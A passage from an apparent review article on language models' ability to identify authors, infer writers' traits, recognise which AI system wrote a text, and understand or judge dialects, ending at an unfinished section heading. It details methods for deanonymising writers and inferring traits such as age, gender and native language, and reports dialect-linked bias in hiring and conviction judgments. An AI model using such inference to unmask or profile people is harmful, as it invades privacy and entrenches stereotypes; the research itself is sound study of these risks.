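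In the study, the model named the correct author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty human researchers. Random guessing among the five names would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the people did worse than chance. The people's top four choices included the correct author only 61% of the time, while four random picks would include the correct author 80% of the time. Something in the task or the scoring probably worked against the people, so the comparison is not good evidence of how much better models are than people.

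The same study found that authors' seniority made little difference. This seems to conflict with the exposure results, but the senior and junior authors co-wrote the same papers, so the text was the same for both. The model was also given the names, so it didn't need to recall them. Its shortlists of about two names included the senior author 54% of the time and the junior author 52%. A random shortlist of two would include each of them 40% of the time, so there was only a small effect for seniority to change.

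Unlike a paper's topic, a peer review's topic is little help in identifying its author. When Desai and colleagues asked Opus who had reviewed a paper, it was right for 2% of reviews given only the paper's title and abstract, and for 28% given the review itself. Some of that gain comes from the review's content, because reviewers sometimes cite their own work. Fable named 80% of the public reviewers who did so and 17% of the others.

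Paraphrasing gives a rougher but broader estimate. The researchers told Gemini to rewrite each text twice, hiding the author's style but keeping the content, and then asked Opus to name the author again. The last column shows the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

| Texts | Original accuracy | Accuracy after rewriting | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
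| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Wording seems to matter a lot for private reviews and hardly at all for papers. The drop for stories is surprisingly small, perhaps because Opus mostly names well-known authors, whose plots, characters and themes survive a rewrite. The shares are approximate because a rewrite can drop a telling detail, which would exaggerate the role of style, or keep a habit such as the order of the arguments, which would understate it. Like TruesightBench, the test shows only which clues a finished model uses.

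The *Oz* books separate style from topic more cleanly, because two authors wrote about the same world and characters. L. Frank Baum created the series, and Ruth Plumly Thompson continued it. The fifteenth book appeared under Baum's name, but scholars now credit it to Thompson. Stropkay and colleagues trained a separate small GPT-2 model on each author and found that Thompson's model predicted the disputed book better than Baum's did. Each model also did better than the other on a book its author had written outside the series, so the models had learned more than the vocabulary of *Oz*. They trained each model only on its author's novels, about 640,000 tokens per author in the main comparison, and few Reddit users have written that much.

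A general skill would also work on writers the model has never seen. Miralles-González and colleagues came closer to testing this by supplying the candidates and samples of their writing in the prompt. They again used their neutral paraphrases, and chose the candidate whose samples, on average, made the original wording most probable to a base model. On three collections of fiction, a Llama model with one billion parameters was right 44%, 52% and 72% of the time, and one with eight billion was right 71%, 70% and 89%. The larger model beat every network in the comparison that other researchers had trained to represent style. On a messy collection of company emails, both models were right only about 22% of the time.

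Nobody had taught these base models to compare authors, so the skill is a latent capability. However, some of the stories may have been in the training data. The skill could be more robust than stored knowledge of individuals. Filtering Jodie's posts out of the training data would remove what a model knows about her, but the model might still learn from other people's writing how to match two samples of hers.

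### When the author is a machine

Language models also have recognisable writing habits. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 75 prompts, then asked five models which company's system had written each text. Because the prompts were the same, the five models could not use topic to identify the company, so this is a better test of style than most tests with human authors.

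Fable named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Opus and Gemini were right for about 98%. The clues in their explanations included GPT models' missing comma before "and" in a list, Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. The models did much worse on texts from the other eight companies, where Fable was right 35% of the time. The high scores are partly due to how often the models answer with one of the three big names. When Fable answered "Anthropic", it was right 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", 39%.

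Many of those mistakes involve recent open models. Fable recognised 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but none by its successor, Kimi K3. It attributed nearly all of the Kimi K3 texts to Claude. It also mistook texts by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for Claude's. Fable and the other strong detectors attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT. They did the same with xAI's Grok 4.7, which is not an open model.

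A likely cause is distillation, training one model on another's output. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. A detector might also name a well-known model when the text comes from a model newer than its training data. To check, the researchers compared the frequencies of common words, punctuation and other surface features, an approach similar to Mosteller and Wallace's. By that measure, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were closest to a Claude model, so the resemblance is real. Synthetic text can evidently pass on the style of the model that wrote it.

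Writers can therefore be told apart by style if they have consistent habits, whether or not they are human. It's less clear whether a model could learn to do this without human training text. The models in these tests were trained on plenty of human writing, and probably a lot of machine writing too. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 are AI-generated. A model trained only on the output of many AI systems might learn to distinguish those systems but still be poor at distinguishing people, who vary in other ways.

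### Recognising a style and imitating it

Models are much worse at writing like an ordinary person than these results might suggest. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, to imitate 400 everyday writers. For each imitation, the model received five samples of the writer's work and a summary of what to write. A separate program, trained on the writers' real texts, then judged who had written the result.

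When Gemini 2.0 Flash imitated Reddit users, the program's five best guesses included the imitated user 36% of the time, compared with 90% for the users' real posts. For imitations of news writers, the figure was 92%, but it was 88% even when the model had no samples of the writer's work, so most of that apparent success must have come from the topic. Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two made little difference.

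Those models are now old, but *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) found similar problems in six models available in January 2026. The researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers because each wrote in a consistent style, which should have made the task easier, but most of the models still failed. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than people reuse their own.

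Newer models may do better with writers they already know. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus and asked who had written it. Opus named the target from at least one of the two imitations for 45% of the accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. But Opus was judging its own imitations, and might recognise a caricature that the user's friends would not. It could also have identified the target from the imitations' topics rather than their style.

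Models may identify writers better than they imitate them partly because identification needs less information. To name a writer, a model only needs enough evidence to rank that person above everyone else, and one rare habit may be enough. Imitation requires it to get many of the writer's habits right at once while suppressing its own. Post-training, which gives an assistant a default voice, may make imitation harder, although neither imitation study compared assistants with their base models.

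A model that fails at imitation may therefore still be good at recognising style, so researchers shouldn't use one ability to test the other. Failures of imitation matter more for synthetic training data, because developers who ask a model to write in many personas rely on its ability to imitate. If the model can't write like an ordinary forum user even when given samples, its persona text is unlikely to teach another model how such people write.

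## Inferring a writer's traits

A model can't name Jodie unless her writing, or something about her, appeared in its training data or the prompt. It may still guess that she comes from the north of England, because many other people there write as she does. Trait inference means estimating characteristics such as age, schooling or native language without naming the person. Bayes' rule applies as before, with a group of people in place of an individual:

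p(group | text) ∝ p(group) · p(text | group)

To learn these links, a model presumably needs writing by many kinds of people, with some sign of who they are, such as a forum profile or a remark like "as a nurse". If so, deleting one person's posts should barely affect the model's ability to infer traits, while deleting most of a group's writing, or rewriting it all in one voice, might affect it a lot.

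### Early tests on strangers

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits of each writer, including age, income and location. The researchers had first read the profiles and labelled every trait they could work out. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels they felt reasonably sure of. The figure was 97.8% for sex and 62.5% for income. In one example, a commuter complains of waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4's guess is Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common.

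The labels came from careful human readers, though, not from the Reddit users. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with those readers, and only on traits they could detect.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, instead used details that people had given about themselves. GPT-3.5 received about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012. The baseline in the table uses only how common each answer is.

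| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The model was good at inferring the first three traits, but on sexual orientation it did much worse than someone who always answered "straight". People talk about themselves in dating profiles, which makes the task easier. The model inferred gender with 80% accuracy on student essays, compared with 90% on the profiles. The essays were on set topics and too recent to be in the training data, so they are better evidence that the model can use style, although two students answering the same question can still choose different examples.

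### From single posts to whole chat histories

Accuracy in newer studies depends heavily on the trait and on how much text the model sees. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to remove messages in which users stated things like their age or gender, then asked the same model to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of a group's members it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. A conventional classifier scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model did only slightly better on age.

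The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the writer was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. The score for country is also partly due to language, since most people who write to ChatGPT in Portuguese from these four countries are Brazilian.

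Single social media posts give a model much less evidence about their writer. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts, averaging 92 characters, by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about nine traits. In a side test, a Claude model guessed the writer's gender correctly 69% of the time, against 54% for always giving the more common answer, and ideology 35% of the time, against 31%. It showed no clear gain on the other seven traits. Its 79% accuracy for race only matched the share of writers who were white, and it recognised only 17% of the Black writers. GPT-4o Mini and a Gemini model declined to answer for 76 to 99% of posts, depending on the trait, so the test shows little about what they could have inferred.

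Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested more recent models on three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. When the models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, while Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 did no better than guessing. Lee then asked for an age without offering any options. For the 17-year-old's answer, Fable gave an estimate within three years of the true age, or a range that included it, in only 26% of trials. Gemini did so in 33%, and Grok and DeepSeek never did.

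Lee used these texts because they defy age stereotypes, with the teenager writing formally and the 45-year-old joking about hockey tickets. They show that several models wrongly treat formal writing as a sign of an older writer. But three texts can't show how well a model estimates the ages of ordinary teenagers, which is what matters for a service that uses such estimates to protect children.

Personality is even harder to infer from text. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which estimates from text correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at about 0.25 to 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in those scores.

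### Facts, topic and style

A model can infer a trait from a stated fact, from the topic or from the style. Jodie mentions a "little un", so a small child probably lives with her. A message about a landlord's boiler suggests that she rents her home. The phrase "We've been sat" suggests the north of England, and it is the only one of the three clues that a neutral rewrite would remove.

Removing stated facts weakens trait inference but doesn't stop it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that deleted places, organisations, dates and ages. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the traits that human readers had found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The data has so few of the hardest labels that these last two percentages must mean 9 and 8 correct out of 13, so the smaller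 drop is weak evidence. Anonymising also doesn't separate topic from style, because it leaves in phrases like "hook turn", which a paraphraser would probably keep too.

The topics people write about seem to be enough for a fairly good guess at their political allegiance. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to infer whether people were Democrats or Republicans from their non-political posts alone. When they combined the model's most confident guesses about each person, it scored an F1 of 0.685 on a debating site and 0.799 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Posts on religion were almost as revealing as posts on politics, while posts on sport and music were less so. Informative words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which would remain in most rewrites of the posts.

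Researchers have isolated style best when studying native language. This took effort because, as with other traits, models also use clues other than style. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* that models often relied on names, places and cultural stereotypes, and that telling them to ignore such clues didn't reliably work.

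In a later study, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, therefore masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. They also didn't rely on the model's stated answer. They put a line such as "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text" before each essay and added up the log probabilities of the essay's tokens:

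S(language) = Σ log p(xₜ | language, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

They repeated this for every candidate language and chose the one with the highest score. This applies the Bayes formula above with equal starting probabilities for all groups, and it uses exactly what pretraining teaches. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly among nine languages for 96.0% and 92.0% of texts in two essay collections, and among six languages for 84.1% of texts in a collection of transcribed spoken answers. The first essay collection may have been in the model's training data, but the other two collections were not public when the model came out.

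When the researchers asked the smaller 8B version directly for the writer's native language, it was right only about half as often as with the scoring method, which means that much of its ability did not show in its direct answers.

The same researchers also tested how much editing these clues survive. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), they gave GPT-4o several versions of 450 learner essays, again with names masked. Random guessing among the nine native languages would be right about 11% of the time.

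| Version of the essay | Native language identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal grammar corrections by experts | 85.1% |
| Minimal grammar corrections by software | 84.2% |
| Corrections by a chatbot, with no limit on changes | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by a chatbot | 28.7% |

Spelling and grammar mistakes thus account for little of the accuracy. One Hindi speaker kept writing "As we know", which is correct English. GPT-4o identified the writer's language from the original text, but not from a paraphrase that used the phrase less often and changed other wording. Overall, paraphrasing removed more than three quarters of the accuracy above chance. Dropped content probably explains little of that loss. *ECHO* (2026), a study of linking anonymous peer reviews to paper submissions, measured content and style separately. After heavy AI rewriting, style provided 0.17 bits of information,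 down from 0.43, while content provided 1.09 bits, down from 1.12.

### The model's internal estimate of the user

A chatbot may estimate a user's traits without mentioning them. Researchers look for such estimates with linear probes. Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

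p(trait) = σ(w · x)

The function σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Because a probe is simple, high accuracy suggests that the model already represents the trait in an accessible form.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a Llama 2 chat model to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable labeled real conversations, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to write conversations involving users with specified traits. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 94 to 98% accurate.

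A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the estimate and watched the answers. They trained a second set of probes and added a multiple of each probe's weights, v, to the model's internal numbers:

x′ = x + N · v

For each trait, the researchers asked the tested model 30 questions with its estimate pushed in opposite directions, for example towards "male" and then "female". GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings for 93 to 100% of the questions. In one case, the tested model's original answer included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the estimate set to low status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. This is an example of the unequal treatment that such estimates can cause.

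Chen and colleagues then tried the probes on 19 real people. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group and 11 were women. Always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time on average, so this result is weak evidence about whether the probes work on real users.

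Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) raise another problem in *Reading Between the Prompts*: the invented users in that study revealed their traits mostly through stereotypes. They trained probes on three open models using only introductions in which users stated a trait or gave no information, then continued the conversations with fixed templates. Mentioning stereotypically female hobbies could shift a model's estimate towards "female", sometimes even after the user had said he was a man. Pushing the model's internal numbers towards the stated identity largely corrected this. Because the templates kept the wording constant, the experiment shows that topic affects a model's estimate of its user, but it can't show whether style does.

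### Learning about groups without their writing

A model might learn the same links from a linguistics textbook that describes how Hindi speakers write English, or from synthetic dialogues with labelled personas. None of the studies above trained a language model on either kind of text, so they can't show how much trait inference depends on human quirks. They do suggest that this dependence varies by trait.

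A model that infers a writer's traits from topic may hardly need the personal quirks of human-written text. It could learn from an encyclopedia that most programmers are men and then make many of the same guesses about ChatGPT users' gender, including wrongly guessing that female programmers are men. Inferring native language seems to depend much more on the quirks. GPT-4o was almost as accurate after experts had corrected the writers' errors, so it must have used subtler habits. Textbooks list typical errors but are unlikely to record how often speakers of each language write phrases like "As we know".

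The mix of writers in the training data may also matter. When GPT-4o was unsure about a paraphrased essay, it often answered Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, most often answered Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each model defaults to the native language of the learners whose English was most common in its training data, though they didn't test this.

Labelled personas would supply examples as well as rules, but a generator may make its characters too typical. In the synthetic conversations that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-4 recovered the assigned age group 88% of the time and the gender 93% of the time. Real people are often harder to classify, as the formal 17-year-old shows. Any comparison of models trained on persona text and on human text should therefore include people who don't fit stereotypes. If the test covers only typical writers, the persona model could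 score as well as the human-text model and still misjudge atypical ones.

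## Recognising and understanding dialects

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, shared by a group of people, usually because of where or among whom they grew up. Linguists treat the standard language of schoolbooks as another variety, one with higher prestige. Dialect features are therefore personal traces that many writers share. Jodie's "we've been sat" and Prakash's "do the needful" follow the conventions of their own dialects.

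Researchers have studied African American English most. More than 30 million people speak it, and linguists also call it African American Language. One of its rules is habitual "be": "He be walking to school" means that he usually walks to school, not that he is walking there now. Four things that a model might do with this sentence and its standard paraphrase, "He usually walks to school", often get run together:

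- Detecting the dialect: labelling the first sentence as African American English and the second as standard.
- Understanding it: giving the same answer for both sentences when asked how he will probably get to school tomorrow.
- Writing it: producing "he be walking" where a speaker of the dialect would.
- Judging its speakers: rating the person who said the first sentence as less intelligent or less employable.

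Judging people by their dialect is a bias rather than a skill, but a model can only do it if it responds to dialect. The example also shows that a dialect feature can affect a sentence's meaning, because a rewriter that "corrects" the first sentence to "He is walking to school" changes a fact as well as the style.

### Detecting a dialect and writing it

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested recognition and understanding on the same 100 excerpts from recorded interviews between African American speakers who knew each other well. They first asked models whether each excerpt contained habitual "be" or any of four other dialect features. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.91 with reasoning and 0.69 without it. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65, and an older classifier trained for this task reached 0.73. The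 models rarely missed a feature, but they often reported one that wasn't there. The standard prompts defined each feature and gave an example, so the models needed less knowledge of their own to score well.

The researchers then asked the models to write the next turn of each conversation, without mentioning dialect. At least one of the five features appeared in 14% of the turns people had spoken, but in only 5.0 to 7.5% of the models' turns. Gemini with reasoning, the best detector, used the fewest. The human figure comes from only 100 turns. Each request included a one-line summary, in standard English, of what the turn should say, which may have made the models' writing more standard.

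Open models have a similar tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six of them the openings of real tweets and compared how they rated a standard continuation and a dialect one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, all six leaned towards standard continuations even when the opening was in dialect.

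The same study suggests that a lack of knowledge is not the whole reason. The researchers measured how a model's internal numbers differ between dialect and standard versions of the same text, then added that difference as the model ran. This made the models favour matching dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did. The alternatives included prompt instructions and extra training. The models must already have represented the difference between the varieties for this to work. But all six had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether their preference for standard English began there or in pretraining.

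Dialect speakers may not always want a model to write in their dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favourably the more dialect features the chatbots used. A chatbot that always answers in standard English could still understand users who write in dialect.

### How well models understand dialects

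Researchers can test understanding by asking the same question in two varieties of a language and comparing the scores. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 coding, maths, logic and planning problems in that dialect. The table gives the percentage that each model solved.

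| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| Average of 13 models | 59.7 | 52.9 |

GPT-4o lost most of its points on the planning problems, where its score fell from 78% to 31%. When told to reason step by step, it solved 66% of the dialect versions. So it could work out what most of these problems meant, but often didn't do so when answering directly.

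These models date from 2024. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides more recent figures for English. It also asked models whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the answer changed for 15 to 53% of tweets when a translation into standard English replaced the original. Some of those changes may be due to the translation, which another model wrote. Three native speakers checked 2,000 examples and agreed with one another about 91% of the time on whether the translation kept the meaning.

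Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but speak regional dialects that differ greatly from it. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 3,135 exam-style questions that translators had put into Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Emirati Arabic. Average accuracy was lower in every dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic or English.

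Other Arabic tests have found smaller gaps. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) describes the drop from standard to dialect as "not drastic". *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compared a prestigious and a less prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic by changing one grammatical feature per question. Models usually did slightly better on the prestigious version, but the altered questions kept nearly all of their original clues. Scores were also low overall, reaching at most about 66% where guessing would give 25 to 29%, and changing the dialect can't lower a model's score on questions it can't answer in any variety.

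Models do much worse when they can't rely on the standard language. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether leading models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city, and supply the dialect word for a given definition. They struggled with both, and adding examples or rules to the prompt helped only a little. An exam question in dialect usually shares many words with its standard version, unlike a list of local words. Good scores on translated exams may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a message full of local vocabulary.

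### Judging the speaker

Sociolinguists measure attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear recordings in two varieties, sometimes by the same person, and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. One of their pairs begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with "I am so happy" in the standard version. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives that could come next. For an adjective x, the comparison is

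s(x) = log [ p(x | dialect version) / p(x | standard version) ]

A score above zero means the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. The researchers used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, and unpaired tweets in each variety, to test 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. No prompt mentioned race. Adjectives with high scores included "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". The associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that Americans had reported in surveys since 1933.

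The researchers used the same method to test hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with the dialect, and cook, soldier and guard were among those most associated with it. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. These figures combine the paired and unpaired tweets, so differences in topic may have contributed, although the researchers report consistent results for the two sets.

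Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones, but they were also more biased against its speakers.

Post-training didn't remove the prejudice either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 produced adjectives with an average favourability of 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.22 for GPT-3. But the adjectives linked to the dialect averaged −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing one pair of models can't rule out other causes, but the researchers plausibly suggest that developers and the people who rate answers recognise open racism and train against it, while few of them think to check for prejudice against a dialect.

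Later work supports this explanation. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When only the name in a text changed, all 19 rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. When only the dialect changed, all 19 rated the writer of African American English as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. Hiring bias based on names is well known and easy to test for, so developers may have overcorrected it without correcting the dialect bias.

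Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of features to 35 texts, which probably made them denser in dialect than most real writing. The models called the dialect versions professional in tone 77 points less often, and many people would also see spellings like "walkin" as informal. But 16 of the 19 models also rated the writer as less intelligent, which is harder to defend because an informal tone is no reason to do so.

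The prejudice is stronger when a model compares people directly, as a hiring tool might. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated pairs of tweets on 12 traits. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap between the dialects was about 50% larger when it rated both tweets together than when it rated each alone. Labelling the tweets by dialect widened the gaps further for two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that open mentions of race produce favourable answers. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while these labels named a way of writing, so both results can be true.

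The stereotypes also differ between dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgments about housing. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. The models favoured Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in Nigerian schools and offices, over standard American English when judging tenants, but not when judging possible roommates. A simple bias against unfamiliar English would not produce this pattern.

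### How much dialect text the training data contain

For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 open collections of pretraining text for African American English. In most of the collections, a classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. Filters that discard dialect text account for part of the shortage.

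The true shares are probably lower still. Three native speakers checked documents the classifier had picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The classifier did worst on the documents it was most confident about, only 23% of which contained such features. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Much of the text that looked like genuine dialect was unrepresentative. In C4, a widely used collection, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts with dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person. Others came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the classifier had picked out shared long word sequences with hip-hop lyrics, which are real African American English but not how people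 talk to a landlord or a doctor. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is weak because they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. Their agreement about native speakers was substantial.

A sample made up mostly of lyrics, adverts and parodies can teach a model a stereotype instead of a dialect, because pretraining rewards the model for matching the text it is given. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 documents with habitual "be" are of these kinds, and speakers wrote the other 400 about their own lives. The model then lowers its loss by treating a document with habitual "be" as 60% likely to be a lyric, advert or parody. That estimate fits the training data but misleads the model when a nurse uses the same grammar to ask about her pension.

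People who mock the dialect can also get its grammar wrong. They might write "he be walking to school right now", which is ungrammatical because habitual "be" describes what usually happens. A model that sees enough of these errors could learn to associate "be" with a certain kind of person without learning what it means. It would then be good at detecting the dialect and quick to judge its speakers, but poor at understanding them.

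This account fits the results of Hofmann and colleagues, but it is an inference, because neither they nor Deas and colleagues trained models on better samples of the dialect. Models can also learn prejudice from what other people write about a dialect in standard English, and better samples wouldn't remove that.

### Whether performance follows the amount of dialect text

Researchers often blame weak performance on a shortage of dialect text. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) summarises several studies that associate the two. But dialects with little text also tend to differ from the standard language in other ways, such as vocabulary. Altakrori and colleagues measured how many words the versions of their questions shared with Modern Standard Arabic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Saudi version scored 0.70 and the Moroccan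 version 0.41. If a model does worse in Moroccan Arabic, it may have been trained on less of it, or its knowledge of the standard may help it less. That knowledge can also cause problems in writing. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) points out that a model with a lot of training on a standard language tends to drift towards it when writing a related dialect.

Even a small share of the training data can be a large amount of text. If 0.1% of the 22 trillion tokens used for a K2-Horizon model were in African American English, that would be 22 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. At FineWeb-Edu's share, it would be about 200 million. Both estimates assume that dialect documents are of average length. For a widely spoken dialect, the kind of text may therefore matter more than the quantity, but a city dialect like that of Mainz may have too little writing online.

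The reasoning test by Lin and colleagues gives a rough check on whether heavily curated training data harms the understanding of dialect. It included three of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which were trained on carefully selected, textbook-like text. If such text did harm, these models should have lost more points than the others when the questions changed to African American English. They lost 7.1 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the other ten models. One of the three, Phi-3 Small, lost 36 points on coding problems, but the other two lost much less. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of curated text, which would require matched training runs.

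### Adding real or synthetic dialect

Developers who want more dialect text can collect it from speakers or generate it, either with rules that turn "usually walks" into "be walking" or by having a model do the rewriting. Rule-made dialect is easier for models than dialect written by speakers. When Lin and colleagues used rules to insert features of African American English into standard questions, scores fell less than on versions written by speakers. They conclude that speakers also follow conversational habits that a list of grammatical features doesn't cover. Training on rule-made text would presumably not teach models these habits.

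Dialect speakers are often unimpressed by the dialect that models write. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to generate questions and answers in Bavarian, a group of dialects in southern Germany and Austria. A native speaker classified 70% of a sample of the questions as Standard German. In a survey, 76 dialect speakers rated nine of the model's answers and one human translation from 0 to 3. The model's answers averaged 1.1 for how much dialect they contained, and the translation scored 2.5. The scores were closer for authenticity, or whether respondents would say such a sentence themselves, with 1.4 for the model and 1.8 for the translation. Bavarian varies from place to place, so even a good human translation will sound foreign to many Bavarians.

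More capable models have trouble with varieties of English too. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested models on identifying and writing English dialects, and even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled. Developers therefore can't assume that such a model will write in the dialect they request.

*DiaLLM* (2026) tests reading and writing separately in models given extra training on British, Indian and Australian English. Benchmarks test how the models handle dialect in the input, and native or near-native speakers compare text written by one of the models.

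Automatic scores can overstate how well a model handles dialect. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) compares Korean models trained on real dialect with models trained on synthetic examples. As its title states, the synthetic data look more effective than they are when the measure of success is tied to how the data were made. For example, if developers use one list of dialect words both to generate training text and to score the output, a model can score well by inserting words from the list, even if speakers of the dialect would not recognise the output as their own.

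## Reading feelings, intentions and implied meaning

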